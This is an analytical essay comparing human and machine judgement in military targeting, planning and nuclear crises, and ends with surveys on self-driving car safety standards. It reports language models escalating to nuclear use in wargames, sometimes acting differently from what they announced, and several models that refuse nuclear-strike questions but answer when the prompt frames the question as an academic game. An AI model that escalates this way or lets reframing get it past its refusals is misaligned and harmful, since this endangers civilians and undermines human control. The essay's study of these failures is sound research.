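The Army had reason to expect such errors. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had revealed problems with how Patriot classified aircraft and missiles, but that this information never reached the operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that poor friend-or-foe identification had shown up in many exercises but had not been properly fixed. The crews therefore had to deal with a situation that was new to them, although the Army's testers had seen it before.

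After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain permission, so by Hawley's account the restriction left Patriot unable to fight. No more Iraqi missiles came. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

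### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system, then among the most advanced in the world, recorded what its sensors detected, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew remembered. The times below are in GMT and come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

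| Time | Ship's data on the aircraft | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | About 6,200 feet, sending a civilian code | Announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 28 miles away | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Held fire at 20 miles |
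| 06:53 | Still climbing, about 15 miles away | Began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away at impact | Fired two missiles |

All 290 people on board died.

The first label followed a standing instruction to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The F-14 label came from an operator's mistake with a manual control. The ship received friend-or-foe replies only from a selected area, which the operator had to move by hand to keep up with an aircraft. He left the area near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and the ship picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. Aegis linked only a civilian code to Flight 655. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published schedule and did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes his failure to find it partly to the dark room, a change of time zone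 and the flight's late departure.

In the last minute, a petty officer reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Rogers was watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the desks.

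It is still uncertain why anyone thought the airliner was descending. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The official report also considers a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out the falling range and others heard it as altitude.

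*The Vicennes incident* examines a third explanation, a mix-up of track numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, but the ships' linked computers soon changed this to 4131. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the old number may then have passed to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have been given that of the American aircraft, which was descending. The official report found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out that someone asked for the old number.

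Scenario fulfilment would put more of the blame on the crew, while an automatic change of number without an alert would put more on the equipment's design. *Machine Failing* also reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued in the 1970s for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His employer left it out, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. The ship's large screens did not show altitude at all. Aegis had measured the climb correctly, but its displays made the climb easy to miss.

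The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. This gives limited support for automation, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its accurate data still described an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. An automatic firing rule based on those facts could have killed the same 290 people. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, whereas General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last one may have been pivotal.

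Two sailors on the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, had less advanced equipment but came closer to identifying the aircraft correctly. They recalled judging it to be a civilian flight carrying pilgrims, and said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember being told. The Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time, so its crew could give the aircraft more attention.

### Misplaced trust and missing replies

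The Patriot crew trusted a display that was wrong, while the officers on the Vincennes believed colleagues who contradicted a correct display. Telling crews to trust their equipment more would have helped on the Vincennes, but the Patriot crew had already learned to do that. An independent check would have been more useful in both cases. The Patriot crew needed a link to headquarters to make one, while the senior air-defence officer on the Vincennes needed only to look at his console.

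In both cases, the lack of a reply also counted as evidence of an enemy. The Tornado's equipment was broken. The Iranian pilot was busy talking to air traffic controllers and was probably not listening to the distress frequency the ship was using. One of the ship's warnings, on a separate military frequency, addressed an "Iranian fighter". Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of attackers and 60% of airliners fail to answer such calls. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by only 1.5. If the odds were one in ten before the call, they are still less than one in six afterwards. A person under threat may easily give silence far more weight than that, and so may software whose designers never measured how often friendly aircraft fail to reply.

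### Measured recognition

These accidents show how misidentification happens but not how often. There are some measurements for Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite pictures and other data. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that the software's accuracy could fall to 30% on a snowy day.

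Those results are too old to describe current software. They also omit the analysts' score in snow, so they cannot show whether people coped better with the weather. They don't show how often the software reported a target where there was none, which matters because a program that labelled every vehicle a tank would find every tank but be useless for protecting civilians.

American commanders said at the time that people checked the results. In Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* (2024), Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven helped to find potential targets but did not verify them, and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". Many software errors probably are obvious to a trained analyst with a clear picture and enough time, but the Patriot crew had neither. A person reviewing the results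 can also reject a false target but will not see one that the software missed unless somebody searches the images separately.

A program's own confidence can make review harder. Defense One's 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, the program seemed to perform well at first on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When the Air Force then gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time. The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers, not a measurement of its accuracy. This was a case of distribution shift, and Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

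A reviewer who trusted that confidence would expect 10 errors in every 100 proposals but would get 75. Inspecting the low-confidence answers more closely would not help much, because most of the wrong answers would have high scores. An army can discover this overconfidence only by testing the software on images like those it will process in the field.

The figures from Ukraine mostly measure how often drones hit the targets pilots choose, not how often pilots choose the right ones. Many drones there carry software that steers them over the last few hundred metres after a pilot has chosen the target, so jamming the radio link no longer protects it. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported that such autonomy could raise the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. But if the pilot has locked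 on to a civilian van, the software also makes the drone more likely to hit the van. Matviyuk, an interviewee quoted in Air Force Times, says that an operator always commands the final strike in order to spare civilians, but this describes practice and doesn't measure how often operators are right.

### The strike on a school in Iran

During the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, an apparent US strike hit an elementary school and killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to Lawfare. The strike came days after a public quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and some people speculated that Anthropic's model Claude was partly to blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

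Neither account shows that software proposed the school as a target. American commanders decide what to strike and have a duty to distinguish civilian from military sites. They can order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it was unclear whether anyone had ordered it. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that check on the first day of a campaign.

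Old data could cause such an error with or without AI. If a building becomes a school after an analyst has listed it as military in a database, a program that relies on the entry will propose it as a target, and a reviewer who consults the same database will find nothing wrong. As with the Patriot crew, a human check adds little when it uses the same information as the machine. The official investigation was still under way when Lawfare wrote about the strike, so nobody could yet say how much of the error was due to software, outdated records or hurried review.

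People have made comparable mistakes without AI as the suspected cause. Lawfare also cites two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021. Analysts had watched the targeted car for about eight hours before the 2021 strike, and the Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, among other things. People can therefore misidentify targets, as the Vincennes crew did, even when they have hours to think.

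### Arkin's case for machines that hold fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target or let the enemy fire first. Arkin also thinks it could avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also points to a 2006 survey in which about 10% of American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He doesn't expect machines to be perfect, and has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they meet a high standard.

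The argument about self-protection can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, L the expected deaths if a hostile aircraft gets through, and H the deaths from shooting down an airliner by mistake. Holding fire costs pL lives on average, and firing costs (1 − p)H. Firing saves lives on balance only if:

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose the airliner carries 300 people and an attack on a crewed ship would kill 100. The ship should fire only if p is above 300/400, or 75%. If the ship has no crew and its loss matters as much as a single death, the threshold rises to 300/301, or 99.7%. An uncrewed ship can therefore wait for much stronger evidence before firing, provided its designers program it to give its own survival so little weight.

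This advantage disappears when the machine is protecting people. The Patriot system could not panic, but its crew and the troops nearby were in danger, so the Army gave it rules that favoured early firing. Automating the Vincennes would not have removed Captain Rogers's reason for firing early if the ship had still carried a crew.

The calculation also depends on a reliable value of p. The Air Force's program in effect reported 90% when the true figure was 25%. Software with that error would fire from the crewed ship, where the threshold is 75%, but not from the uncrewed ship, so Arkin's argument still holds under some overconfidence. The argument would fail if the program reported 99.9% for the wrong answer.

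Critics such as Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, object that machines lack the understanding to tell civilians from fighters, who may wear ordinary clothes. Waiting helps only if the evidence will become clearer with time and the machine can recognise when it has. Arkin's case is therefore strongest for weapons that search for distinctive military equipment where there are few civilians, and weakest for weapons used in crowded streets.

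### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which used Claude on classified networks. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, one ruling out fully autonomous weapons and the other concerning mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the AI systems more reliable.

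The Pentagon replied that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. It said it did not want to develop weapons that operated without human involvement. It then declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon's reply is mostly about who should decide, and it has some merit. Elected governments are accountable for how they fight, and a supplier that can forbid a use may not understand the military need for it. But having the right to decide does not make the software more accurate. If the Pentagon really had no plans for weapons without human involvement, Anthropic's limit would have restricted it little in the short term, though it might have wanted to keep the option for later.

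Pentagon policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for realistic testing. Hawley is doubtful about such rules. Patriot had to operate under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice it sometimes meant little more than having somebody at the console. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in effect.

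Hawley accepts automation because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insists on approving every shot, and because people can trust a machine too little as well as too much. He wants crews to learn from experience when the system is reliable, and to train on hard cases instead of drills. Anthropic's objection applies to general-purpose AI models, not to every automatic weapon. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles supports automatic fire when the target is distinctive and time is very short. But its two shootdowns show that the same software needs a separate test for each kind of airspace where an army plans to use it.

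## Military planning and crisis decisions when information is unclear

After a military force has identified what it faces, its planners have to prepare a response, often quickly and with equipment they don't know well. In September 2025, the US Air Force compared people and software at this kind of planning, using problems unfamiliar to both, and the best software did far better than the people. However, the planners knew what they were supposed to achieve, whereas commanders in a crisis may not even know whether an attack is under way. There is much less evidence about how machines perform in that situation.

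### The DASH-3 experiment

The Air Force runs a series of short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied software for the third, held in Las Vegas, and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The task was to produce "courses of action", or sequences of steps to carry out a commander's wishes. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea.

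Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. The organisers saw no hallucinations, or outputs the software had made up.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, explained the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's broad aims to spreadsheets listing missiles and jammers and the probability that each would defeat a given target. Many of the people were overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read. The organisers had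 also deliberately put them under time pressure, which did not affect the software.

Experience was less useful than usual because most participants had trained for the Air Force's air operations, while the problems also involved ships, satellites and cyber operations. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a sergeant who took part in the previous DASH experiment said that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Like Klein's fire commanders, he starts with the usual action for a familiar type of situation, which works badly when the best option is one he has never used.

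The winning company's developers had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into a form the software could use. People had therefore interpreted some of the unfamiliar material before the software started planning. A fairer test of planning ability would give the human planners the same tidy data and a quick way to search it.

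### How far the result can be trusted

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates its ability. If six equally good tools each submit 20 plans, and each plan has a 70% chance of being viable, the highest score will average about 83% through luck alone. This effect is much too small to explain the gap between 48% and 97%, but the other tools may have scored far lower than the best one. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' scores, the number of plans or the grading method.

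The humans probably scored lower than they would in their normal work. They usually plan on classified networks with real performance data, but the experiment used unclassified approximations so that the companies could take part. Some participants were also fairly junior, including an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", which made them good starting points that still needed work.

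Weather may be the simulation's most important omission. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff wrote weather events such as airfield closures into the scenario by hand. In the previous experiment, DASH-2, held in July 2025, software that chose a weapon for each target had made mistakes about weather. A Space Force general told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy, a mistake that is hard to notice without checking the forecast.

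Overall, the DASH-2 software was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. Correcting a single fault would have raised this to more than 90%, so that fault caused at least two-thirds of the tool's errors.

Speed also makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 options for each problem would be invalid. No battle manager can review 300 options in a few minutes, so people look at the few that the software ranks highest. The accuracy of those few matters much more than the average over all 300, but the published results do not report it separately.

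### New facts, fixed rules

DASH-3 tested people and software on unfamiliar equipment and scenarios, but the briefing gave the commander's aims, the spreadsheets gave the odds, and the organisers had a standard for a viable plan. The task involved many facts to remember, little time and a fixed goal, so the machine would be expected to win, based on the task features listed earlier. The result is good evidence that unfamiliar conditions do not by themselves favour people, especially people whose experience is in other areas.

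It is weak evidence of how people and tools perform when the rules change. If, halfway through the hour, the drifting ship turned out to be bait or the government forbade any strike near a certain port, the planners would have to work out which of their assumptions still held. A tool built around the original briefing might keep producing plans that were valid only under the old orders.

The Air Force has started to test conditions closer to a crisis with unclear information. Its July 2026 experiment changed the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, while the scenario was running. Ohlund says in Henley's article, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the experiment series is moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". The article reports no accuracy figures for people or software.

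An experiment in May 2026 linked three kinds of AI tool. The first identified what was in the area, the second matched weapons or sensors to it, and the third wrote the plans. One battle manager said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Errors accumulate when tools are linked this way. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time. An error in the first step is particularly hard to notice because the later tools can still produce a good plan for something that isn't there.

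### Raven Sentry's attack warnings

Planning software usually starts from a description of the situation. Raven Sentry, a model that American and NATO intelligence staff built in Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020, had to infer an enemy's intentions from faint signs. As troops left, the staff lost many of the analysts, aircraft and local contacts that had provided warning of attacks. Spahr (2024), a former chief of staff of the intelligence directorate in Afghanistan, gives an insider's account of the project in *Raven Sentry*.

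The model predicted insurgent attacks on district and provincial government centres, using only unclassified information. Analysts identified the warning signs of past attacks, such as movement along known insurgent routes or civilians closing markets early. Engineers then trained the model on three databases of earlier attacks and connected it to 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news reports and other open information. The model issued a warning when enough unusual activity coincided with conditions that favoured an attack. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit, the moon gave little light and it was not raining.

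By October 2020, analysts judged the model about 70% accurate. In tests covering five violent provinces, it also responded to more than 41 insurgent attacks or similar events, usually with more than 48 hours' warning. Spahr gives no accuracy figure for analysts working without the model, so its accuracy cannot be compared with theirs. He claims the model made analysts more efficient, which is plausible because it could search terabytes of data when there were too few people to do so.

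The 70% is also difficult to interpret because Spahr does not say what counted as a correct prediction. His example of a warning covers the provincial centre of Jalalabad from 1 to 12 July. Suppose insurgents attacked a centre at random, once every ten days on average. The chance of at least one attack in any 12-day period would be:

1 − e^(−12/10) ≈ 70%

A warning issued at random for that centre would then be right 70% of the time, but the same accuracy would be remarkable for a centre that insurgents attacked once a year. The model's accuracy therefore has to be judged against how often attacks happened anyway, and any comparison with analysts would have to use the same places and length of warning.

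Insurgents often repeated themselves, which helped Raven Sentry. Some attacks happened at the same places and times of year, and with the same weapons, as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. These patterns were valid cues in Kahneman and Klein's sense, but people had to find many of them first. Afghan partners pointed out signs that American analysts had not recognised.

The project's staff treated a warning as a reason to look more closely, and compared it with other intelligence before acting. They taught newly arrived analysts about the model's weaknesses so that they would not trust it blindly. Spahr expects adversaries to learn to deceive such systems, often by means as simple as the tyres Iraqi insurgents burned to obscure the view from American aircraft. The Taliban's final offensive in 2021 captured whole provinces in days and would have severely tested a model trained on separate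 raids, but Spahr reports no results from that offensive.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm in a bunker south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre there, which had to decide whether warnings from a new satellite system were genuine. The system then reported four more launches. Relations with the United States were very tense, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn might be cover for an invasion.

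Petrov judged that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). According to *Physics Today*, he also doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

Forden and his co-authors think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced the background light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and this light resembled the hot gases from a missile. The satellite's designers had apparently not anticipated this, so neither the software nor the operators had a procedure for it.

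Petrov's argument about numbers can be written as a change in the odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that he had first put the chance of a real attack at one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose also that 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of false alarms would show so few. The small number then divides the odds by 50:

(1/2) × (0.01/0.5) = 1/100

The chance of a real attack falls to about 1%. But if 20% of real attacks would begin with a few missiles, perhaps to kill the Soviet leadership first, the chance falls only to about 17%. His conclusion therefore depended on a belief about American strategy that could not be tested with satellite data.

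The lack of detections by ground radar was at first weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem. The radars could detect warheads only above the horizon, so even in a real attack they would have shown nothing in the first minutes. The lack of detections became more persuasive as time passed. Petrov could also wait a little, because the satellites were meant to extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to 30. If he had been wrong, Soviet leaders might still have had the radars' shorter warning. The officers on the Vincennes had no similar backup.

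Petrov is the standard example of a human correctly overruling a machine, and he deserves the credit. But the crew of the Vincennes also trusted their expectations over a machine, with disastrous results. The alarm didn't fit Petrov's idea of what an attack would look like, whereas the Vincennes crew were expecting an attack. One success doesn't show how often officers in Petrov's position would judge correctly. He also may not have been the only safeguard, because the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically.

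A simple program could have reached Petrov's conclusion if its designers had programmed it to discount reports of small attacks or to wait for a second kind of sensor. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different view of the missile fields, so that reflections could not cause a false alarm on both satellites at once. Petrov's advantage was that he could consider whether the warning system was at fault before anyone had built that check into it.

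### Language models in wargames

Researchers can't test language models in real nuclear crises, so they use fictional ones. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that varied from one model to another.

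The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players or directly stated what a team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. A commander could not substitute such a model's answer for the advice of a group of experts, although the models in that study are now old.

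The most detailed recent simulation, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. It told only the side whose action it had changed, so the opponent had to interpret the escalation without being told whether it was deliberate.

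At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Counting both sides of the games against itself, each model played 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
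| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through accidents |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons once in six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. Testing it only in open-ended games would have given a very misleading picture of how it behaves when time is running out.

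The other models were also misled. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Its earlier restraint had been useful evidence while many turns remained, but was much weaker evidence when the next turn would be the last. Claude had the information about the deadline but still gave the old pattern too much weight, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with a familiar gauge reading.

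GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached that level in two games because accidents escalated slightly less extreme choices. This is somewhat reassuring about its preferences, but less so about safety. If each turn just below all-out war carries a 10% risk of an accident that starts one, five such turns carry a 41% risk.

### From a game to a real crisis

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government, because the rules of Payne's game reward escalation. The side that takes the more aggressive action generally gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain wins outright. Civilian deaths do not count towards victory or defeat. Many people who would never start a war launch nuclear missiles in computer games for similar reasons. However, the scoring cannot fully explain the models' choices, since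 GPT-5.2 kept losing open-ended games through restraint when escalation would have helped it.

The instructions may also have encouraged aggression. They were modelled on the Cold War and described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and models repeated this phrase when explaining why they had escalated. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions and kept their characteristic styles whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but instructions could make every model more aggressive and still leave large differences between them.

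Because the game had no human players, it also cannot show whether people would have escalated less. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, but human leaders faced real consequences, and he acknowledges that there have been few crises to learn from. He also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios they came with. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, including arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

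There is direct evidence that presenting a decision as a game changes what models do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models each made one decision in a contest over a fictional resource, and only the language of the prompt varied. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusing is safer than recommending a launch, but it would not have helped an officer in Petrov's position, who had to judge whether the warning was real.

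## How much safer people require machines to be

Waymo's cars have had less than a fifth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance. Surveys suggest that most people want a machine to be much safer than a human driver before they let it drive them. Most people prefer a human to choose targets in war, but Americans in one experiment gave up that preference quite readily when the machine was less likely to hit civilians.

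### Measuring acceptable risk on the road

If a survey asks people directly how many times safer a self-driving car should be, many will pick a large round number. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used an indirect method with 499 people in China. One group of 239 judged the risks of human-driven cars, and the other 260 people judged the same risks for self-driving cars.

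Each participant rated a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers counted "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance. For each kind of car, they then fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. They could use the curves to work out what death rate half of the participants, or any other share, would accept.

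Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The results for half of the participants in each country were:

| Road deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable from human-driven cars | 2.1 | 10 |
| Acceptable from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Actual rate | 188 | 85 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a ratio of 4.2 in China and 4.5 in South Korea. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, the ratios were 4.7 and 5.5. The researchers summarise this as people requiring self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

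The 2019 study also proposes a much stricter standard, a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic. It bases this on the difference between the death rate participants would accept from self-driving cars and the actual death rate, which in China was 376 times higher. But Chinese participants who were asked about human-driven cars also wanted a death rate about 90 times lower than the actual one. Most of the gap therefore reflects a dislike of road deaths in general, and only a factor of about four is specific to machines.

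Liu, Wang and Vincent then checked the result more directly. They asked 273 South Korean students how willing they would be, on a scale from 1 to 10, to ride in a taxi that was as safe as the average driver. The average was 6.1 if a person was driving and 4.6 if the taxi drove itself. Another 120 South Koreans rated a self-driving taxi five times as safe. Their average of 5.6 was not significantly different from the score for the human driver. This fits the estimate of four to five times but does not confirm it, because the researchers did not test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might have scored as well.

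Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% less harm. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, so they already exceed the ratio for injuries in both countries. Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether they also exceed it for deaths. Americans may not set the same standard, since the interviewers recruited participants in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls in two Asian countries.

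### Drivers who rate themselves above average

A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver is unattractive to people who think they drive even more safely than the car. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied this belief in three surveys with a total of 4,566 American participants.

In the first survey, 1,745 people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. They also said how safe a ride-hailing company's rides, either in a self-driving car or with a human driver, would have to be before they would take one. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. If someone actually had 66% fewer accidents than average, that car's accident rate would be about 2.6 times their own (90 / 34), so refusing to ride in it would make sense.

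Most drivers can be safer than the mean. If the worst 10% of drivers cause half of all accidents, the other 90% cause the other half, so their accident rate is 0.5 / 0.9, or 56% of the average. Those drivers could truthfully say that they have fewer accidents than average, and a car that was 10% better than average would be less safe than a typical one of them.

The second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however uneven accident rates are. The median answer was 76%, so many respondents must have overrated themselves. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving higher also demanded more safety from self-driving cars.

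In the third survey, Shariff and colleagues tested whether people would accept self-driving cars more readily after learning that they overrate themselves. They told about half of the 1,925 participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average, with driving as one of the examples. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile for safety instead of the 73rd, and they lowered the standard they set for human drivers. The researchers detected no change in their standard for self-driving cars.

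Overconfidence may therefore explain less of the demand for safer machines than the first two surveys suggest. Some people may tend to choose high numbers, which would raise both their ratings of themselves and the safety standard they set for machines, without one causing the other.

On average, participants in the third survey wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. As in China, people also want a human who drives them to be safer than average, so only the difference of 11 percentage points is specific to machines.

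### Recent surveys and the effect of experience

Complaints about human drivers seem to do little to make people favour machine drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults. Nearly half said people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier, and 78% called phone use at the wheel a major local problem. The survey also asked whether AI would drive someone from one place to another better or worse than a person would.

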